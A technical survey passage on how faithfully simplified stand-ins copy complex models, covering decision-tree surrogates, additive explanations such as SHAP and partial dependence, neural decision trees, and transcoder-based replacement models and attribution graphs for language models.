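No other arrangement of rectangles does better than the strips. Suppose a tree has $L$ leaves, and the diagonal runs through one of them for a horizontal distance $s$. That leaf contains a square of side $s$ that the diagonal cuts in half, so the leaf is wrong on an area of at least $s^2/2$ whichever output it gives. These distances add up to 1 across the leaves, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each is $1/L$. The total disagreement is therefore at least $L \times (1/L)^2/2 = 1/(2L)$. For 50 leaves this is 1 percent, which the strips achieve.

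The usual remedy is to allow slanted splits, which *Proper decision trees* (2025) recommends when the true boundary is slanted. With the slanted split "Is income larger than the loan?", a tree needs only two leaves to copy the network. The loan tree at the start did something similar by splitting on debt as a percentage of income. With debt and income as separate features, that split would have needed a staircase, but someone had to know in advance that the ratio mattered. Software can search for slanted splits automatically, but a split that combines a dozen features is hard to read. An additive model can also copy this network exactly, by subtracting the loan from income and approving if the result is positive.

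The 1 percent figure depends on the applications being spread evenly. Suppose they come in pairs with the same loan $t$, one with income $t + \delta$ and the other with income $t - \delta$, where $t$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The network approves the first applicant in each pair and refuses the second. A tree can get both right only if one of its income thresholds falls between the two incomes, and each threshold separates at most a fraction $2\delta$ of the pairs. A tree with 50 leaves has 49 splits, so if $\delta$ is 0.001, it separates at most 9.8 percent of the pairs. It gets one applicant wrong in each remaining pair, so its fidelity is at most 54.9 percent.

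Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) prove the general version in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*. For any tree size, there is a set of points in the plane that a single straight line separates perfectly but that every tree of that size classifies barely better than guessing. This matters to the lender because applicants close to the boundary are probably the most likely to ask why they were refused.

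### Parity

Suppose a lamp has $n$ switches and is on exactly when an odd number of them are up, so flipping any one switch turns the lamp on or off. The function from switch positions to the lamp's state is called parity. We assume each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the others.

With three switches, a tree that tests the first two has four leaves. In the leaf where both are up, the lamp is on if the third switch is up and off if it is down, so either output is wrong half the time. The same holds for any leaf whose path skips a switch, because the settings that reach the leaf form pairs that differ only in that switch, and the lamp is on in exactly one setting of each pair. A tree of depth less than $n$ therefore has a fidelity of exactly 50 percent, the same as a tree that tests no switches.

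An exact copy has to ask about every switch on every path, which takes $2^n$ leaves. That is 8 leaves for three switches, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. A tree can get part of the way by asking every question on only some paths. Each leaf at full depth covers one setting, so with $m$ such leaves the fidelity is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{2^{n+1}}$$

With twenty switches, a tree needs about 210,000 leaves to reach 60 percent fidelity. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove a slightly looser bound, that a tree with a fidelity of $0.5 + \gamma$ needs at least $\gamma 2^n$ leaves.

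Additive models do no better here. With two or more switches, the lamp is on half the time whether the first switch is up or down, and the same is true of every other switch. The best additive model therefore assigns each switch an effect of zero and always predicts one half.

Parity is nevertheless easy to describe, and a person who knows the rule can work out the lamp's state by counting. A tree could also copy it with a single test if that test could check whether the number of raised switches is odd. A function that needs a huge tree is therefore complicated in terms of the tests the tree may use, but people may still be able to understand it.

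Real data are rarely this hard to fit. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined datasets from earlier research on interpretable trees. On most of them, removing less than 12 percent of the points left a clear gap between the two classes, and removing, on average, less than another 7 percent made the classes separable by a weighted sum of the features. These results are about the data, but a surrogate has to copy a model, which may be more irregular.

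They also prove that when a weighted sum separates the data with some room to spare (a margin $\gamma$), the number of leaves an ordinary greedy tree needs does not depend on the number of features. For an allowed error $\varepsilon$, that number is $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$. This is reassuring in theory, but it does not guarantee a tree small enough to read. At a margin of 0.1 and an error of 10 percent, the number comes to 10 raised to some multiple of 100.

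A risk score, which adds a few points for each condition that holds, has a much better guarantee. One such score predicts whether a bank's client will open an account after a marketing call. It gives 2 or 4 points for each of five conditions, such as an earlier successful call, and predicts "yes" if the total exceeds 7. Written as a tree that tests the five conditions in turn, the same score would have up to 32 leaves.

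### When a fixed depth is enough

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) asked which functions shallow trees can approximate whatever the distribution of the inputs. The answer depends on the target function and on the class of splits the tree may use. They mainly consider simple classes, meaning those with bounded VC dimension.

The VC dimension of a class of splits is the size of the largest set of points that the class can divide in every possible way. A straight line in the plane can divide the three corners of a triangle into two labelled sides in all eight possible ways. Lines cannot do this for any set of four points. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, for example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The VC dimension of straight lines is therefore 3. Convex polygons have no finite VC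 dimension, because we can place any number of points on a circle and draw a polygon through any subset of them, leaving the rest outside.

Bressan and colleagues prove that, for any target function and any class of splits with bounded VC dimension, exactly one of these statements is true:

- Approximation fails. Under some distribution, no tree gets below a certain error, however deep it is.
- Approximation works, but without a uniform bound on depth. Trees can reach any accuracy under any distribution, but no formula gives a sufficient depth from the accuracy alone.
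- A constant depth suffices for every distribution and every accuracy.

A disk illustrates all three. The target is 1 inside a circle of radius 1 and 0 outside it. A tree that uses only vertical cuts gives the same prediction for a point inside the circle and a point directly above it that lies outside. If half the data lie at each of these two points, the error is 50 percent however deep the tree is.

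A tree that can use any straight cut can approximate the disk as closely as we like. For example, it can give each point the label of the nearest example in a large labeled set, which divides the plane into cells with straight edges. But if the data are concentrated in a ring around the disk's edge, we should expect the tree to need more cuts as the ring gets thinner, so no single number of cuts would be enough to reach a given accuracy for every distribution of the data.

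Now suppose no data fall between the circle and a slightly larger one of radius $1 + \mu$. A polygon that fits in the gap then classifies every data point correctly, whatever the distribution. An octagon is enough for a gap of 0.1, and a tree of depth 8 can test the octagon's sides one at a time. A gap of 0.01 requires 23 sides, and a gap of 0.001 requires 71.

Surprisingly, the theorem shows that either a constant depth is enough or there is no bound on depth at all. We might have expected some functions to need a few more levels each time the allowed error falls tenfold, as the diagonal did when its depth went from 6 to 9 for evenly spread applications. But applications can also crowd around the boundary, as the pairs did, so there is no bound on depth if the tree tests one feature at a time. If it can compare income with the loan, a depth of 1 is always enough.

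The proof depends on whether trees of some fixed depth $d$ can always beat guessing by a fixed amount $\gamma$. If they can, then for any finite sample of inputs, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a random mixture of these trees that is right on each input with probability at least $1/2 + \gamma$. A majority vote among enough trees from the mixture is right on every input in the sample. Because the VC dimension is bounded, the number of trees needed, $r$, does not depend on the distribution or the accuracy, and a large enough sample represents the whole distribution. Attaching the trees to each other's leaves, as in the construction for copying a forest exactly, turns the vote into one tree of depth $r \times d$.

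If no fixed depth is enough for trees to beat guessing by $\gamma$ on every distribution, then for each depth there is a distribution on which no tree of that depth does so. Bressan and colleagues combine these distributions into a single one on which any proposed formula for the depth fails.

The theorem does not limit the size of the constant. Parity counts as having constant depth because a tree that asks about all $n$ switches is exact under every distribution, but for 100 switches that depth is 100 and the tree needs about $10^{30}$ leaves. Bressan and colleagues call every function in this group "uniformly interpretable", although nobody could read some of them as trees. When the VC dimension is unbounded, they prove only that a depth of $\frac{d}{2\gamma^2}\log\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}$ is enough, and they leave open whether a constant depth would also be enough. If trees of depth $d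 = 2$ always beat guessing by $\gamma = 10$ percentage points, the formula gives a depth of several hundred for an error of $\varepsilon = 1$ percent.

The theorem may also be stricter than the lender needs. It covers every possible distribution of applicants, but the lender has only one, so a function with no uniform bound may still be easy to copy on its actual applicants. The bound matters more if the mix of applicants is likely to change.

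### Finding a small tree that exists

The theorem also doesn't cover how the tree is found. Suppose a lamp has twenty switches, but only switches 3 and 7 are wired up, and the lamp is on when exactly one of them is up. A tree with four leaves copies it exactly. A greedy method splits on whichever switch most reduces the Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the outputs are. At the start, the lamp is on in half the settings, so the impurity is 0.5. After a split on any single switch, including switch 3, the lamp is still on in half the settings on each side, so the impurity stays at 0.5. Switch 3 therefore scores no better than the eighteen switches that do nothing. With unlucky choices, the method could split on all eighteen first and produce a tree with 262,144 leaves and a fidelity of 50 percent.

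*Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses this function to show that no method of this type can guarantee a tree close in size to the smallest. The paper's alternative scores a switch by how well small groups of switches that include it predict the output. Switches 3 and 7 predict the lamp perfectly as a pair, so both get high scores. The paper proves that this works for every target when inputs are uniform, although the tree may be considerably larger than the best one. The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of features, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

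TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues are also greedy, so they could produce a very bad tree for a function like this even with unlimited data.

There may be no efficient general method for finding small trees that copy a model. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) proves that even if we can query the model freely and know that a tree with $s$ leaves copies it, it is NP-hard to find a tree that nearly always agrees with the model and has at most $Cs$ leaves, for any constant $C \geq 1$. The fastest general method known dates from 1989 and guarantees only a tree with $n^{O(\log s)}$ leaves for $n$ features. These are worst cases, and real networks may be easier, but a large extracted tree is still weak evidence that no small one exists.

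### What additive explanations leave out

Many popular explanations give one number or one curve per feature, which people naturally read as separate effects. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turned such explanations back into predictors to test how much of a model they convey.

The simplest case is the partial dependence plot. To draw the curve for debt, set debt to 10 percent of income in every record, leave the other features alone, run the model on all the records and average its outputs. Then do the same for 20 percent, 30 percent and so on. To predict the model's output for a new applicant, start from the model's average output, read off how far each feature's curve lies above or below its own average at the applicant's value, and add up these differences:

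$$g(x) = \text{average output} + \sum_j c_j(x_j)$$

Here $c_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, shifted to average zero. Nothing else is fitted, so a good prediction has to come from the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer measure the prediction's fidelity by its R² against the model's own outputs on unseen records. When they shuffled the values along each partial dependence curve, the average R² fell from 0.702 to −0.654, which is worse than always predicting the model's average output.

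Selbæk and Hammer also tested accumulated local effects (ALE), which builds a curve from small changes in a feature near its real values, and two methods that explain one prediction at a time. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. LIME's local weights give a similar set of contributions. To get a curve from either method, they sorted the records by a feature's value into 20 bins of equal size, averaged the feature's contributions in each bin and joined the averages with straight lines.

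A model's additive share of variance is the R² of the sum of its partial dependence curves. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model is $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2$. Setting $x_1$ to +1 and averaging over $x_2$ gives +1, and setting it to −1 gives −1. The curves are therefore $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their sum leaves out the product. Each of the three terms has a variance of 1, so the additive share is 2/3, compared with zero for parity.

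Selbæk and Hammer prove that, when the features are independent, the sum of partial dependence curves is the best possible additive approximation of the model. The additive share is then the most that any additive explanation can capture, and the remainder must come from interactions. A low score can therefore mean that the model is not additive, rather than that the explanation is bad.

The limit no longer holds when features depend on each other. Suppose the model is $f = x_1 x_2$, where both features follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The partial dependence curves are flat, because the average of $x_2$ is zero whatever value we give $x_1$, so the additive share is zero. But if the features have a correlation of 0.9, $x_2$ is usually close to $x_1$, and the product is close to $x_1^2$, which is a function of one feature. The best multiple of $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, plus a constant,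 then has an R² of 0.99. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the R² is 0.64. The partial dependence curves stay flat because they average over combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$.

Selbæk and Hammer compared each explanation's score on real data with the additive share, its supposed limit. The explanation scored higher in 48 percent of all combinations of dataset, model and method, excluding partial dependence itself.

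The study used 13 real datasets, including ones on concrete strength, spam and wine quality, and 9 synthetic ones. Five of the synthetic datasets had independent features and additive shares from 100 percent to about 25 percent. Three others had increasingly correlated features, and the last had a numerical target. The opaque models were random forests, gradient-boosted trees (in which each tree corrects the ones before it), neural networks and support vector machines (smooth models built around selected training examples).

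Selbæk and Hammer also found a way to detect the problem. With independent features, multiplying each partial dependence curve by a fitted weight cannot improve the prediction except by chance. An improvement therefore suggests dependence. This table shows the relative gain in R² on the three correlated datasets:

| Correlation between features | Gradient-boosted trees (%) | Neural network (%) | Random forest (%) | Support vector machine (%) |
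|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 | 4.8 | 18.0 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.1 | 59.0 | 3.9 | 38.0 |

On the independent datasets, the gain stayed within 0.4 percent of zero for every model type except the random forest, where it was negative. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but did not test, that the two smooth models gain more because their outputs can become extreme on unrealistic combinations of features, while a tree's outputs stay within the range of its leaf values.

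On the real datasets, SHAP had the highest average R² at 0.798, followed by ALE at 0.713, partial dependence at 0.702 and LIME at 0.540. LIME rose to 0.762 with fitted weights, which suggests that much of its error came from effects of the wrong size. SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets but on none of the five datasets with independent features. Selbæk and Hammer excluded another real dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on one model that the result dominated the averages. Including it would probably have widened the gap between SHAP and partial dependence.

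Even the best explanations left about a fifth of the models' variation unexplained. Curves for pairs of features could recover some of it, but the spam dataset, with 57 features, would need 1,596 of them. Most of the missing variation seems to matter little for predicting outcomes. The opaque models ranked a random positive case above a random negative one with probability 0.917, compared with 0.895 for the SHAP-based predictor and 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the true outcomes. Selbæk and Hammer take this as mild support for keeping the opaque model and explaining it. The same results could also support using the additive model, which is nearly as accurate and whose curves describe exactly how it works. Even if refusals rarely depended on an interaction, an applicant whose refusal did would get a wrong explanation from SHAP's curves.

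### Local surrogates and deeper networks

A surrogate can match a model more easily near one input than across all inputs. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted trees to a network that had learned to separate two rings of points. As they shrank the region around the chosen input, the trees became smaller and their fidelity rose, but the explanation applied to fewer cases, which they call lower coverage.

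In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) compared three local surrogates for networks with four hidden layers: LIME's usual linear model, an ordinary decision tree and a neural decision tree, which replaces each yes/no split with a gradual transition. An applicant just below a threshold goes partly down both branches, and the output combines the leaves' predictions. The neural tree starts as an ordinary tree, and training then adjusts all its splits together to match the network.

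Their measure of fidelity was the R² between the surrogate's outputs and the network's on random variants of the input:

| Dataset | What the network predicts | Linear model | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | Malignant or benign | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | Species of flower | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | Grape variety | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
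| Digits | Handwritten digit | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Covertype | Type of forest | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | House value | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | Disease progression | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | Sale price | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The linear model beat the ordinary tree on Diabetes and Ames Housing. We would expect this if those networks were close to linear near most inputs, since a tree has to approximate a slope with steps, as it did with the diagonal. On California Housing the tree scored three times as high as the linear model, so neither form is reliably better.

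Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also tested the effect of adding hidden layers to the networks one at a time. With three or more layers, the linear model's R² was often below 0.2 and sometimes close to zero. The ordinary tree did somewhat better at first but stopped improving or declined after two or three layers. The neural decision tree's score stayed high throughout. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute the linear model's decline to curvature. They argue informally that its error within a radius $r$ of the input is at least proportional to $r^2$ times the curvature there. Halving the radius would then cut this minimum error to a quarter.

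The decline with depth is plausible, but the evidence for it is not clear-cut. The networks in the table already had four hidden layers, yet the linear model scored above 0.2 on all eight datasets and above 0.86 on two, so depth alone does not determine how well a linear surrogate does. Some of the datasets are also tiny (Iris has 150 flowers and Wine has 178 wines), so extra layers may have made the networks more irregular without making them better at the task.

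A linear surrogate may score low partly because of how the software samples the neighbourhood, and not only because it is linear. GLIME, a variant of LIME that keeps the linear model but samples the neighbourhood differently, scored 0.825 on Breast Cancer and 0.913 on Ames Housing, better than the neural decision tree on both.

The neural decision tree has higher fidelity but is harder to read. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that a person can still trace the path from the top to a leaf, but because the splits are gradual, several leaves contribute to the output and a single path is only part of the calculation. The tree's explanations also varied more between runs on some datasets. On Digits, repeated explanations of the same input had an average similarity of 0.816, compared with 0.980 for the linear model. A similarity of 1 means that the explanations point to the same features in the same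 proportions.

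## Simplified stand-ins for language models

A language model takes a whole text as input and gives a probability for each of thousands of tokens that could come next. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. A small decision tree fitted to these outputs would miss nearly all of the model's behavior, so researchers usually replace one kind of part inside the model with something easier to read, leave the rest in place, and study the result as a stand-in for the original.

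Most current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token, and each layer adds to this list in two ways. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of units also called neurons, processes each token separately.

### Nested brackets

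Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested stand-ins on a task where the right answer is always known. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 levels deep. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")". They scored the transformers on predicting closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening brackets.

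The transformers appear to have learned a sensible method, in which the first layer computes each position's nesting depth and the second finds the most recent unmatched opening bracket at the current depth. To do this, the second layer computes a list of numbers for the current position, called a query, and one for each earlier position, called a key. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position gets.

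Friedman and colleagues simplified this second layer in three ways:

- Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which keys and queries vary most across 1,000 training sequences. The stand-in keeps the first few directions and drops the rest.
- Clustering sorts the keys and queries from the same sequences into groups. The stand-in replaces each key or query with the center of the nearest group.
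- One-hot attention gives all the attention to the position with the highest score. It needs no data.

They then compared the stand-ins with the original on new sequences. Some repeated a pattern of opening and closing brackets from training but used different bracket types. Others had a new pattern or deeper nesting.

| Test sequences | Accuracy of the original | Stand-in with four dimensions | Stand-in with one-hot attention |
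|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structure | 100% | Agrees almost always | Agrees closely |
| New structure, familiar depth | Nearly 100% | Often disagrees | Agrees closely |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Often disagrees | Slightly more accurate than the original |

Someone who studied the four-dimensional stand-in might conclude that the transformer had memorised the training structures, although it had learned a method that works on new ones. Someone who studied the one-hot stand-in would instead overestimate how well the transformer copes with deep nesting, because one-hot attention removes a flaw in the original. On deep sequences, the original sometimes gives the right position the most attention but spreads too much of the rest over other positions.

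The low-dimensional stand-ins seem to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. When the original model and an eight-dimensional stand-in made mistakes at shallow depths, both tended to attend to brackets two levels too high or too low, so they still got the parity right. At depths 11 and 12, the stand-in failed in cases where the original succeeded.

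Fitting the stand-in to more varied sequences might help, but Friedman and colleagues doubt that it would always be enough. Singular value decomposition keeps whatever varies most, so a feature that accounts for 1 percent of the variation is among the first it discards, even if the model relies on that feature for unusual inputs.

The researchers found a similar gap in larger transformers that they trained to predict the next character of Java functions. They simplified one attention head (one of several attention units that work in parallel within a layer) at a time. The stand-ins agreed with the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. They found no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

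The gap was widest where the model had to use one exact piece of context, such as when closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function. One attention head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Simplifying that head to 16 dimensions cut agreement on repeated words to 75 percent in Java and to as low as 61 percent in the unfamiliar languages. The models were small and each experiment simplified only one component, so the results do not show how large the gap would be for a stand-in that replaces parts of every layer.

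### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Singular value decomposition describes a model's internal state with fewer numbers. The methods now common for language models use far more numbers but allow only a few to be nonzero at once.

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property such as "is written in French". Suppose a network has only one number to store two features that rarely occur together. It can use positive values for French and negative values for mentions of a dog. A method that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both features almost perfectly if they are rare enough, but Shi and colleagues show that any linear method leaves at least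 half of each feature's variation unexplained.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to undo this packing. It approximates the numbers at one point in a language model as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. This sum describes the model's state at that point but not how the next MLP transforms it. A transcoder covers that step by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024), transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

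Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the output of their own layer's MLP and of every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the active features $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

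Each row of the encoder $W_{enc}$ gives the weights for one feature, and JumpReLU sets the weighted sum to zero unless it passes a threshold. The decoder $W_{dec}$ determines what an active feature adds to each layer. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the transcoder, to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

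where $y^{\ell}$ is the MLP's true output, and $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ joins all of feature $i$'s decoder weights into one long list. This is the same trade between disagreement and complexity as for a surrogate tree. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at one, so for strongly active features the second term roughly counts how many are on. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

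Researchers measure the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy by reporting the number of features active per token and the reconstruction error. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, a transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 percent. A low error does not guarantee that the features are useful, and some researchers object to judging sparse autoencoders by this measure.

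### Token agreement and error nodes

A replacement model is a copy of the language model in which the transcoder's output replaces every MLP's output, while attention works as before. For the 18-layer model, the largest replacement model and the original gave the highest probability to the same next token on about 50 percent of prompts. The test was hard because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Errors also build up from layer to layer, since each layer of the replacement model receives slightly wrong inputs of a kind that the transcoder was not trained on.

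*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 98.7 percent for a replacement model of Qwen-3 0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. The test used 50 prompts for each of three steps by which a chatbot manages its memory: extracting facts from a conversation, deciding what to do with a stored fact, and answering from memory. Each prompt ended partway through a fixed answer format. In the second step, the only valid answers were ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. The two figures come from different models and very different inputs, so they are poor evidence that replacement models have improved since 2025.

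For a single prompt, researchers can make the stand-in's outputs match the original model's exactly. They record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a fixed correction. They also freeze the attention shares, which makes the features' effects on one another linear. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a local replacement model and draw it as an attribution graph. Its nodes are tokens, features, outputs and the corrections, which are called error nodes. Each edge shows how much one node contributes to another.

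An error node affects later nodes but has no inputs, so a researcher who traces an output back to one can go no further. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware, where the request was written in scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and researchers could not tell from the graph where the refusal came from. Perfect agreement on that prompt was not evidence of understanding, because the correction guarantees agreement however little of the computation the features account for.

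Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation the error nodes account for. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, averaged with more weight on important nodes. The replacement score counts only influence that runs all the way from the input tokens to the output. Suppose every node in a chain gets 80 percent of its input from the previous node and 20 percent from an error node. Completeness is 0.80 for a chain of any length, but the replacement score is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for two steps and $0.8^4 = 0.41$ for four.

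On an example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while single-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Much of this difference seems to come from path length. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the single-layer ones.

The full graphs can have millions of edges, so researchers prune them and count the deleted nodes as error. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for one with 55 and 0.58 for one with 27. Circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks, can lose far more when they are made of sparse autoencoder features. Shi and colleagues cite a faithfulness of 0.21 for such circuits once they are small enough to interpret. On the usual scale, a circuit that scores 1 does the task alone as well as the whole model, so one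 that scores 0.21 leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. Because the score compares performance, it is closer to fidelity than to faithfulness in the strict sense.

### Inferring a mechanism from its stand-in

Even a stand-in that agrees perfectly with the original may work differently, as with the two programs for summing whole numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares replacement models to model organisms in biology, such as mice, which researchers study on the assumption that they resemble the organism the researchers want to understand.

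Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail. They hope to reduce the risk by training on varied texts and by making the transcoder match every layer's MLP, instead of only the final output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives an example in which matching every layer is not enough. The researchers built a tiny network by hand to compute

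$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, like the lamp with two working switches. True is +1 and false is −1. The first layer has four neurons, which handle the XORs:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second layer has one neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which gives the answer. If $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, then $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and $i$ is 1.

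The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, none of its second-layer features was active. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the intermediate results and the final answer directly. In the network, the answer depends on the intermediate results, so setting $e$ to 0 in the example above changes $i$ from 1 to 0. The stand-in has no path from $e$ to $i$, so it predicts no change.

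The stand-in therefore omits one of the network's steps and adds a direct path from the inputs to the answer. The training objective favors this. If a first-layer feature has decoder weights of length 1 for the first layer, adding weights of length 1 for the second raises the joint length only to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and tanh shrinks the extra penalty further. Activating a separate second-layer feature would add as much penalty as the first one did.

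Language models show signs of the same bias, although nobody knows their true circuits. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Single-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while those in the single-layer graphs were spread evenly across layers. The two kinds of graph could lead a reader to opposite conclusions about whether the model looks up an answer or works it out in stages.

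One commenter objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The researchers answered that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than correct predictions. The objection seems right for a user who only needs predictions, but someone who edits or disables part of a model needs a faithful circuit, because the edit acts on the real one.

A mechanism can also be missing from the graph because the method is not designed to capture it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for the token after "(b)", but because the attention shares were frozen, it did not show how the model had picked out 1945. Graphs also show only active features by default, so they omit Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for being unable to answer a question when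 a familiar name suppresses them.

The memory study by Mao and colleagues shows how easily researchers can base a claim about a model on a missing signal. The team switched off the ten most important features for each step and compared the effect with switching off random features. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.259 for deciding what to do with a fact, but only 0.004 for extracting facts and 0.012 for answering, neither distinguishable from zero. They conclude that small models make decisions about memory before they can reliably handle its content. Yet this model answered 34 percent of the questions correctly, so it must process the content somehow.

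Mao and colleagues specify that "no detectable signal" refers to the MLP pathway they traced, with attention held fixed. The computation might run through attention or involve more than ten features. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the difference for extracting facts rose from 0.224 to 0.358 when they switched off 100 features instead of ten. The evidence better supports the weaker conclusion that small models have no concentrated MLP circuit for these steps.

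### Testing the stand-in against the original

The main defence of replacement models is that researchers use them to form hypotheses, which they then test on the original model. Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The attribution graph included a feature for Texas that led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature in the original model and added one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld regard this as good evidence, because a wrong account would probably have predicted an effect that did not occur. They add that such tests reduce the problem but do not remove it, since the features still belong to the transcoder.

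Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs on a larger scale by switching off one feature at a time and measuring the effect on later features. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the squared error was already about 40 percent. Many layers later, the replacement model's predictions were much worse, and the size of a predicted effect could be badly wrong.

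Such interventions are better at confirming a mechanism in the graph than at ruling out one that is missing from it, because researchers cannot suppress a feature the transcoder never learned. In the XOR network, they would have to intervene on the original neurons to discover that $i$ depends on $e$.

Causal abstraction tests do this systematically. The researcher hypothesizes that some part of the original model represents a particular quantity, such as nesting depth in the bracket model, then runs the model on two sequences and copies that part's activity from one run into the other. The output should stay the same if the two depths match and change as the hypothesis predicts if they differ. If a swap between depths 4 and 6 changed the answer, for example, that would refute the hypothesis that the part records only whether the depth is odd or even. Causal scrubbing extends the idea to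 a whole circuit by randomly swapping all activity that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable and measuring how much performance drops. The results still depend on which swaps the researcher makes, and the tests can refute only hypotheses that somebody has thought of.

Comparing derivatives is a check that needs no hypothesis. The functions $x$ and $x + \sin(2\pi x)$ have the same value at every whole number, but their slopes there are 1 and about 7.3. An MLP's derivatives form its Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with a small change in each input. A transcoder that reproduces the MLP's outputs can have a very different Jacobian.

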